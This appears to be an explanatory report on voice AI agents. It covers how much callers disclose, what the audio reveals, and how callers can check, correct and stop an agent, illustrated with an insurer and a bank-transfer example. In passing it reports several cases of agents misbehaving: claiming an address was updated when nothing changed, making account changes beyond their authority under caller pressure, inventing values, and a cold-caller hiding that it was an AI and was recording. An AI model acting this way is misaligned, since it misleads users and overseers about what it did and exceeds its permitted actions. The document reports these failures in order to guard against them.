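- *Agreement with a form.* In *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025), people's scores on a standard depression questionnaire typically differed by one point between a voice chatbot and a form they completed alone, with no consistent bias. People could have remembered their earlier answers, but the voice doesn't seem to have made them hide symptoms.
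- *Relevant detail.* Jabarian and Henkel found that 42% of AI job interviews covered enough of the required topics to count as comprehensive, compared with 39% of human ones. Applicants want to impress either interviewer, so this tells us little about candour.
- *Length.* In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), people gave much longer answers by voice than by text, but the typed answers were often denser.
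- *Personal content.* Fang and colleagues used a language model to score four weeks of ChatGPT conversations. Text users disclosed more than voice users, perhaps because nobody can overhear typing. The engaging voice drew out more information and thoughts than the neutral voice, but not more feelings.

People's beliefs about the speaker can also affect how much they disclose. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which 22 people typed to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a research assistant called Sam. They wrote more to Sam, even though most suspected that both were bots. If this holds for speech, telling callers that they are speaking to an AI may make them say less, which would protect those who would otherwise disclose too much.

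These results suggest that the two forces affect different kinds of disclosure. People seem readier to admit an embarrassing fact when no human is listening, and may be readier still on a form. A friendly, humanlike agent seems to get people to talk more and volunteer more. This is only a hypothesis, because none of these studies of conversational agents both compared them with human callers and checked sensitive answers against records. *Validating AI Voice Agent Methodologies for Behavioral Data Collection in Kenya* describes a planned trial that would come closer. It would randomly assign 800 people to a human or an AI caller and test their honesty, partly with a scale that detects people who describe themselves too favourably.

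For now, designers should not treat a caller's willingness to talk as a sign of comfort. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) examined the interviews that people had found least comfortable, and reported that those who disliked discussing subjects such as discrimination seldom told the AI interviewer but often said so in a survey afterwards. An agent may also miss the signs that people do give. Using automated scoring, Fang and colleagues found that the engaging voice ignored users' boundaries in about 14% of its messages, compared with 3% for text. They suggest that the voice may have cut people off before they could finish a thought.

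### What the sound gives away

*Do We Reveal More or Less About Ourselves*, by Bonezzi, Melzner and Meyvis, distinguishes verbal disclosure, which is what people choose to say, from nonverbal disclosure, which is usually involuntary and includes the sound of the voice and any noise around the caller. According to the paper, a firm could use nonverbal disclosure to infer things such as a caller's emotions, health conditions, current activities, habits, ethnicity, personality and identity.

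They conclude that speaking can make people disclose either more or less in words, but every call also conveys nonverbal information. When a phone agent asks for a policy number, it also picks up the caller's accent and any background sound, such as an argument in the next room, whereas a web form collects only the number.

That a firm can infer something doesn't mean it will be right, and the items on the list are not equally believable.

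| In the audio | How a firm could check it | How it could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A child, traffic, a television or a second speaker | Listen to the recording | The child may be a neighbour's |
| Accent or approximate age | Compare it with what callers say about themselves | An accent doesn't establish ethnicity or nationality |
| Mood, illness or personality | Seldom possible during a call | A shaky voice may mean fear, a cold or a poor line |

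Background sounds are the most reliable information callers reveal, because anyone can replay the recording to check them. Leybzon and colleagues' AI interviewer kept working despite crying children, traffic and television, and sometimes understood respondents whom human reviewers struggled to make out, so callers may be wrong to assume that a noisy room hides what they say. The noise can also reveal things about people nearby, who haven't heard any announcement and don't know a firm is recording them.

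Claims about mood and health need much stronger evidence. Suppose 10 of every 100 callers have depression, and a program flags 80% of them but also 20% of everyone else. It would flag eight people with depression and 18 without, so about seven in ten flags would be wrong. Hesitation is also a poor sign of fraud, because listeners in Goupil and colleagues' study heard doubt and dishonesty in nearly the same cues. The supplier of such a program should be able to show its error rates on real phone calls for different accents and ages. Even an accurate program would need a purpose that callers would accept, and it would have to meet the legal duties on emotion recognition.

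A wrong inference can do as much harm as a right one. For example, an insurer might mark a caller as "possibly intoxicated" because of slurred speech that was actually caused by a stroke.

### What to ask, and how

The insurer can limit all this through data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping only what a task needs. Its agent has to collect details of what leaked and when, and speech suits that well because the caller may have to explain. The task doesn't require the caller to say a bank account number aloud on a train.

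| Information | Best way to collect it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What happened and what is damaged | Speech | It needs explaining and is rarely embarrassing |
| Account number or date of birth | Keypad | People nearby can't hear it |
| Yes-or-no question about health, debt or drinking | Keypad or web form, with a way to skip | People can refuse without having to lie |
| Long account of illness or violence | The caller's choice of form, AI or person | People differ in whom they want to tell |

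The Michigan respondents answered the automated voice with the keypad, so some of their candour may have come from not having to speak. A voice agent that makes people answer aloud, as a smart speaker does because it has no keypad, could lose that advantage. But keypad entry can also expose information, because each key makes a distinct tone. Anyone who plays the insurer's recording can recover the number unless the insurer has removed the tones.

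The insurer should offer both a voice interface and a form. *AI Conversational Interviewing* describes voice as risky if it is the only option, and many of its participants preferred to type, but Maurya's results show why people who have difficulty reading may need voice.

A warning has to come before the disclosure it is about. According to ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026), a radio host in Brisbane spoke for several minutes to "Daniel" before realising that he was an AI. The agent reportedly didn't say at first that it was recording her either. The insurer's agent should mention the recording before it asks "How can I help?", because many callers respond to that question with the whole story. It can then give a more specific warning just before a sensitive question:

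> "You can answer the next question on the keypad, so nobody near you hears, or skip it."

This takes about seven seconds, which is too long to repeat before every question but reasonable before one about health. Callers also need to know who will get the answer, because they may tell a machine something they wouldn't tell a person, without realising that a claims handler will read it later.

The agent should not encourage callers to share personal details that the claim doesn't need. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* cites several studies of chatbots that share something about themselves so that users will do the same. A phone agent that says "I get stressed by leaks too" would be making up an experience to get the caller to share their own.

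### What to keep

Recordings help settle disputes, but they also contain the nonverbal disclosures. A sensible compromise is to let only the staff who handle disputes play the audio, and to delete it when the period for complaints ends. The facts that the insurer used can stay in the claim file.

The insurer should not calculate scores for mood, accent or personality just because the software offers them. It should also get separate permission before using recordings to train a model. If the insurer doesn't need tone of voice, it can expose less by using a separate program to transcribe speech instead of a speech-to-speech model, because the language model then normally receives only the transcript. The transcript may still include remarks from someone else in the room.

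### Finding excessive disclosure in call logs

Disclosure is excessive when the firm receives personal information that the task doesn't need. Fuller disclosure is sometimes useful, as when a clinic asks about alcohol. Suppose the insurer's agent asks a caller to "tell me everything that happened", and the call log contains these entries.

| Entry in the log | Needed for the claim? | How it got there |
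|---|---|---|
| Kitchen pipe burst at about 6 p.m. | Yes | The agent asked |
| House empty since morning | Yes | The agent asked |
| Caller was having chemotherapy | No | The caller volunteered it |
| Husband moved out in May | No | The agent asked why nobody was home |
| "Caller anxious" | No | The software inferred it from tone |
| Daughter's name | No | The microphone picked it up |

The last column shows what to fix. The insurer can delete the question about why nobody was home, turn off the mood label and filter out background speech. The mention of chemotherapy is harder to prevent because the caller chose to bring it up, but a narrower opening question ("What's damaged, and when did you notice?") would give callers less reason to share such details.

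Logs of real conversations can be both intrusive and incomplete. Sattva's *What We Learned* describes an AI agent that called scholarship recipients in India. One student said that savings and the sale of family land had paid for their education. The agent recorded the land sale but missed the savings, so the log contained a sensitive fact about the family and a misleading account of its finances.

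To find patterns, the insurer could have staff review a random sample of calls and count the unneeded personal facts per 100 calls, separating those the agent asked for, those the caller volunteered and those the software inferred. Reviewers should have access to only as much of each call as they need, or the review will itself spread private information. If a warmer voice raises the count without helping more callers complete their claims, it draws out information without benefiting them. A firm that measures only how much callers say would miss this and might treat the increase as a success, as when truck drivers gave more information to an agent that said "uh".

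The logs should also include how many callers skip each question or hang up after it. Neither figure counts people who answered reluctantly, so the insurer should text some callers afterwards to ask whether any question made them uncomfortable.

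## Letting users check, correct and stop a voice agent

During a call, the caller is usually the only person who can stop a mistake, because staff who review call logs find it afterward. The caller has to notice the error, interrupt the agent, give a correction, check that it worked and undo anything the agent has already done. If that fails, they have to reach a person. A screen helps with each of these steps, so a phone line needs other ways to support them.

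| Step | On a screen | By sound |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The request and the answer stay in view | The agent repeats the request as part of its answer |
| Interrupt | A "cancel" button | The word "stop", or a key on the phone |
| Correct | Edit the wrong field | Spell or type the wrong detail again |
| Verify | A summary page | A read-back, or a text message during the call |
| Undo | An "undo" button | A delay before the action takes effect, and an easy way to cancel |
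| Reach a person | A chat button or phone number | "I want a person", or a key that always works |

### Noticing an error

In *Look at Me When I Talk to You*, Cuadra, Lee and colleagues (2021) filmed 21 people, mostly students, asking Alexa whatever they liked for about 15 minutes each. Alexa answered correctly 597 times, wrongly 458 times and not at all 92 times. It stated wrong answers as confidently as right ones, and the researchers thought this made people slower to notice the mistakes. They didn't time the delay or try a more hesitant voice, so this is only an observation.

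Users can notice a misheard request more easily when the agent's reply includes what it heard. In the paper's opening example, someone asks Alexa to spell "seven" and it spells "salmon" instead. Alexa says the word before spelling it, so the listener knows at once what went wrong. If an agent gives a temperature without naming the town, the listener can't tell from the reply whether it checked the right one.

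Cuadra and colleagues showed online workers silent clips of participants' faces. The workers could tell whether Alexa had answered correctly only 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. A phone agent can't see a caller frown, as a person answering face to face might, so it needs to make corrections easy instead of waiting for signs of confusion.

Users can't detect some other errors, even by listening carefully. In a test reported in *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), an agent told a customer "I've updated your shipping address" without changing anything. False assurances like this help explain why the simulated callers in *VAmoS Part Deux* so often thought a failed task was done. The firm's software should therefore let the agent say "I've updated it" only after the database confirms the change.

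### Deciding whether to check

Even people who can easily check an answer often don't. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a text chatbot that got half of them wrong. A button opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded the pages people visited. Of the 199 people, 82 consulted websites other than AI tools on every question, and 63 never did.

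People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check an answer elsewhere. Whether the answer was right made no detectable difference to checking, although people checked somewhat more when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot. Yazan and colleagues treat trust as an attitude people had before the task, but they measured it afterward, so noticing a chatbot's error may have lowered it.

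People in the experiment used a text chatbot and could search with one click. Checking an answer takes more effort on the phone, so a firm that leaves checking to callers will probably protect mainly those who were already wary. Friendliness may make this worse, because people in the experiment agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot used warm words and emojis.

Callers can at least question the agent. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 368,644 replies to chatbot answers that people could have checked. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support for the answer or disputed it. The conversations were in text, and a language model classified the replies.

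Callers can often check a voice agent's answer only by asking "Are you sure?", which means relying on the same system that made the mistake. The agent should therefore look the answer up again instead of just repeating it more firmly.

### Error rates in speech and in text

Benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems, show how many mistakes users would need to catch. Most benchmarks for voice agents use a second AI to play the caller. Ray and colleagues gave agents 278 customer service tasks, such as returning goods or changing a flight, and checked whether the right changes appeared in the database. *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) set a simpler task, in which the agent had to obtain one missing detail, such as a name or date, and record it exactly.

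*SpeechGym* (2026) counted conversations in which the agent chose the right action but used a misheard value, such as a wrong digit in an order number. *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, 2026) took an existing text test of how well models use software tools and converted it into speech.

| Test | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues: tasks completed | 85% | 31–51% with clear audio, 26–38% with noise, accents and interruptions |
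| Ray and Barres: detail recorded exactly | 100% | About 54% in ordinary conditions |
| *SpeechGym*: conversations with a misheard value | 2% | 32% |
| Laskar: score on tool use | Baseline | 1.8 to 4.8 points lower |

The first gap overstates the effect of sound because the 85% came from GPT-5, which could reason at length before each reply. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't do this, completed 54%, close to the best voice agent's 51% in clear audio. Laskar's much smaller gap also suggests that a model may understand a spoken request nearly as well as a typed one. Much of the remaining trouble seems to come from names, codes and addresses, where one wrong character can make the whole task fail.

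The problem persists in newer models, as the low completion rates in *VAmoS Part Deux* show. Agents did worse on its calls about energy bills than on the credit card calls in *VAmoS Bench* (2026), where they completed 43% to 71%. The energy calls included background noise. When a television was on, the average completion rate fell from 38.7% to 8.6%, and some agents responded to the broadcast.

A caller's accent can also affect whether a voice agent completes a task. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 systems on simulated calls about flights, staff services and IT support. When callers had a French accent, systems that chain separate programs had task completion rates 10 percentage points lower on average. None of the three speech-to-speech models became significantly less accurate.

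A good test call is weak evidence that the next one will go well. One agent in Ray and Barres's study passed about 75% of its tasks in each of three identical runs, but only 51.5% of the tasks were passed in all three.

### Interrupting the agent

An agent that stops whenever it hears a sound is easy to interrupt, but callers may silence it by accident. A caller who says "mm-hmm" to show that they are listening could cut the agent off while it is explaining an important exclusion. Ray and colleagues found that OpenAI's agent always responded when it should, but ignored only 6% of coughs, "mm-hmm"s and remarks to other people. Google's agent ignored 54% of these sounds, but scored only 69% for replying and giving way when it should.

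Short commands can also fail. Bogavelli and colleagues found that many voice agents built as chains of programs often didn't respond to short utterances, which could include "stop" and "no", or to spelled-out words. A key press doesn't depend on speech recognition, so a bank could tell callers at the start that the star key always stops the agent. This would also help callers who have a television on in the background.

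Negi, Rawat and Jain (2026) point out in *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* that stopping an agent's speech doesn't necessarily stop an action already under way. None of the three system reports they examined in detail included a measurement of what happened to the task after an interruption. In one system, callers couldn't interrupt while the agent was using a tool. A bank's agent should therefore check the payment system before telling a caller that it has stopped and no money has moved.

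The agent may also act before the caller has finished speaking. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems on recordings of real speech. The five speech-to-speech systems started using tools too early at rates of 11% to 42%. Acting early saves time and does no harm when the agent is looking up a balance, but if it is sending money, the caller has no chance to correct the amount.

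### Correcting what the agent heard

The same recordings included people changing their minds mid-sentence. The best system handled these corrections properly 59% of the time, while the chain of separate programs did so 18% of the time. These figures are rough because there were only about 20 such recordings.

Ray and Barres studied repairs over several turns. The agents got a detail wrong at first in 42% to 69% of cases, depending on the system. Two of the three systems they analysed checked about two-thirds of their wrong details and half of their right ones, so their checking was somewhat selective. The third checked nearly everything. Only 24% to 37% of the errors that agents checked were eventually corrected. Agents often repeated the mistake or made up a new value. No system checked more often with the caller voice it understood worst.

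When agents were instructed to spell or read back each detail, correct it and get confirmation before saving it, their success across quiet, noisy and interrupted calls rose by 14 to 31 percentage points. This routine added 21 to 28 seconds to a call. Even then, agents succeeded in all three conditions on only 37% to 54% of tasks, although the simulated callers always spelled accurately.

When a voice agent misses part of a sentence, it can save time by asking the caller to repeat only that part. *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) tests questions such as "What did you say before 'so we'?" In some of the paper's examples, the software misheard the reply as well.

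If the agent fails twice to capture a detail, it should switch to another method. Callers can type numbers on the keypad. For names, the agent can offer the closest matches from a list, such as the people a customer has paid before. Without a list, the agents that Ray and Barres tested got medicine names right in all three conditions 2% of the time, compared with 60% for dates.

### Fifteen pounds or fifty

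Suppose a caller tells a bank's agent, "Send fifteen pounds to Sam," and the agent hears "fifty". The words differ mainly in their stress and a final "n", which is easy to lose on a poor line. The bank has three ways to give the caller a chance to catch the error.

| Method | What the caller hears or sees | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit confirmation | "I'm sending fifty pounds to Sam. Anything else?" | The caller objects before the money moves |
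| Read-back | "That's fifty pounds, five zero, to Sam Reed. Shall I send it?" | The caller listens before saying yes |
| Second channel | The bank's app shows "£50.00 to Sam Reed", with buttons to approve or cancel | The caller can open the app and reads the amount |

Implicit confirmation adds almost no time, but it treats silence as agreement. It suits actions that are easy to reverse, such as changing the date of a reminder.

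A read-back requires the caller to answer, but the caller can mishear it just as the agent can mishear the original request. If the agent says only "fifty", a caller who expects "fifteen" may hear "fifteen". Saying the digits as well makes the difference much clearer, because "five zero" doesn't sound like "one five".

Ray and Barres's results may overstate how well read-backs work with people, because their simulated callers received the agent's words as text and couldn't mishear them. Ray and Barres also didn't test amounts of money, implicit confirmation or a second channel, so the case for choosing between the three methods rests mostly on reasoning.

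The second channel is the strongest check because the caller can see "£50.00" for as long as they need. It works only if the app shows the payment that the bank's system is about to make. A message written by the language model could show £15 while the system sends £50.

Suppose a caller asks a bank's voice agent to send Sam fifteen dollars, and the agent hears "fifty". If the caller says "No, fifteen", the agent could mishear it again, so it should ask the caller to type the amount. The bank can also hold the payment for ten minutes and tell the caller how to cancel it. Once the money has gone, getting it back may depend on Sam agreeing to return it.

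### When a confirmation is worth the time

A confirmation is worth making if

chance of an error × share of errors it catches × harm of an error > cost of the extra time.

Suppose the agent mishears the amount in 2 of every 100 transfers, and callers value their time at £15 an hour. Reading the amount back takes five seconds, or about 2p of the caller's time, and catches 80% of the errors. On these invented figures, the read-back is worthwhile whenever an error would do more than about £1.30 of harm, which is true of nearly every payment.

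Approving the payment in the app takes 30 seconds and catches 95% of errors. Compared with the read-back, it takes another 10p worth of the caller's time and prevents three more errors per 1,000 transfers, so it is worth using only when an error would do more than about £35 of harm. Mishearing £15 as £50 would send £35 too much, so the app is barely worth using for this transfer. If the caller had said "fifteen thousand", the same mishearing would send £35,000 too much, and the app would clearly be worth using.

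The calculation leaves out the effect of repetition. If callers became so used to read-backs that they caught only 20% of errors, the harm would have to exceed about £5 to justify a read-back.

The bank can demand less of callers' attention by having software check the details it can. In a small test by Ray and Barres, where each call involved several details, automatically checking each detail and retrying the wrong ones raised the share of fully correct calls from 64% to 82%. A bank can check whether Sam Reed is a saved payee and whether the balance is large enough without asking the caller. Only the caller knows that the amount should be £15, so the agent should use its one question to confirm the complete payment.

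### Callers with no screen to fall back on

A blind caller may have no quick way to look at an amount, and a sighted caller has the same problem while driving. A text message or app can still help many blind people, because a screen reader (software that reads text aloud) lets them review the amount one digit at a time. The agent has to stop talking while they do this, or they will have to follow two voices at once.

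A bank shouldn't make its app the only way to approve a payment. It could let callers type the amount, hear the digits as often as they want, and approve or cancel with a key. When a caller says "Say that again," the agent should repeat the same words. The agent also needs to wait, because someone checking a message with a screen reader may be silent for half a minute.

Simulated callers can't show how blind people catch errors. Some may catch more errors than average because they have years of practice with synthetic speech, and others may rely on the agent more because checking takes so much effort. The bank should have blind customers try transfers in which the agent sometimes gets the amount wrong, and count how many wrong payments they approve.

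### What a transcript leaves out

To find out what happened on a call, the bank needs the recording and a log of the agent's actions, not just a transcript. Bogavelli and colleagues warn that an agent can speak a wrong confirmation code or amount without the error showing in the transcript. For example, when one program writes the reply and another speaks it, the text may correctly read "£15" while the speech software garbles it.

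Ray and Barres used an AI judge to compare agents' speech with the intended words and found clear mismatches in 2.1% to 4.1% of utterances. If mismatches occurred at random in 3% of utterances, nearly half of calls with 20 agent turns would contain at least one.

Even an accurate transcript may not show that the delivery was misleading. An agent may rush through "You can't get this money back once it's gone", or say it so cheerfully that the caller takes it as a formality, and it will still look like a fair warning in writing. A reviewer has to listen to the call to find out whether the warning was as clear as the offer before it.

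The transcript also leaves out how the caller sounded. One scenario in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) has an agent recruit volunteers for a food drive and judge whether people who say yes mean it.

*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tests whether voice agents follow the relevant industry's written rules when the sound of a call should change what they do. It keeps the caller's words the same and changes the audio. US guidance on fraud against older people, for example, treats a second voice coaching the caller as a warning sign, so an agent should respond differently to "Send fifteen thousand pounds to Sam" if someone in the background is whispering the amount.

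### Choosing which calls to review

The bank should review a random sample of calls as well as calls that look risky. It can estimate how common errors are only from the random sample. If reviewers find 6 wrong payments in 200 random calls, the best estimate of the error rate is 3%, though the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 6%.

The other sample should include interrupted calls and calls with large payments, repeated spellings or someone asking "Are you sure?" Complaints aren't enough, because callers who believed a false assurance don't know they have reason to complain.

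Reviewers should first listen without the transcript and write down the amount they hear, because reading "fifteen" makes it easier to hear "fifteen". They can then compare their note with the transcript and the payment record. A bank buying an agent should ask whether the supplier's tests included this comparison. Negi and colleagues found that only 13 of 91 published evaluations checked either the agent's actions or their results.

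### When to hand over to a person

A caller who asks for a person should get one, as the law sometimes requires. The bank also needs rules for callers who don't ask. The agent should hand over the call when:

- two attempts to correct the same detail have failed
- what the agent said doesn't match the payment record, and it can't fix the difference
- a second voice seems to be telling the caller what to say
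- the caller seems confused or in danger
- the caller keeps pressing for something that the agent isn't allowed to do.

The last rule matters because a persistent caller can get an agent to exceed its authority. *SpeechGym* describes agents that made account changes they weren't allowed to make when callers were insistent and emotional. The bank's software should block such changes rather than rely on the agent to refuse.

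Anger alone is a poor reason to transfer a caller to a person. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, agents transferred 7.6% of angry callers and 4.1% of calm ones, although none of the tasks required a person. The two groups had different tasks, so anger may not explain the difference. But if anger does make a transfer more likely, calm callers with the same problem will wait longer to reach a person.

The agent should tell the staff member what the caller wanted, what it has already done and which detail is in doubt. The staff member should then ask the caller for that detail again. Otherwise, an unconfirmed "fifty" could pass from the agent's notes into the bank's records.

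### An acceptance checklist

Before the bank lets the agent move money, it should run these tests several times each, over real phone lines, with background noise and a range of accents:

- "Stop" and the star key both halt the agent and any unsent payment, and the agent correctly says whether money has moved.
- The agent never says that a payment is done before the payment record confirms it.
- When the agent reads back a wrong amount on purpose, enough callers catch it to meet a target that the bank set in advance.
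- A caller whose correction fails twice can type the amount or speak to a person.
- Blind callers can check, correct and cancel a payment without help.
- For any call, reviewers can match what the caller heard with what the agent did.
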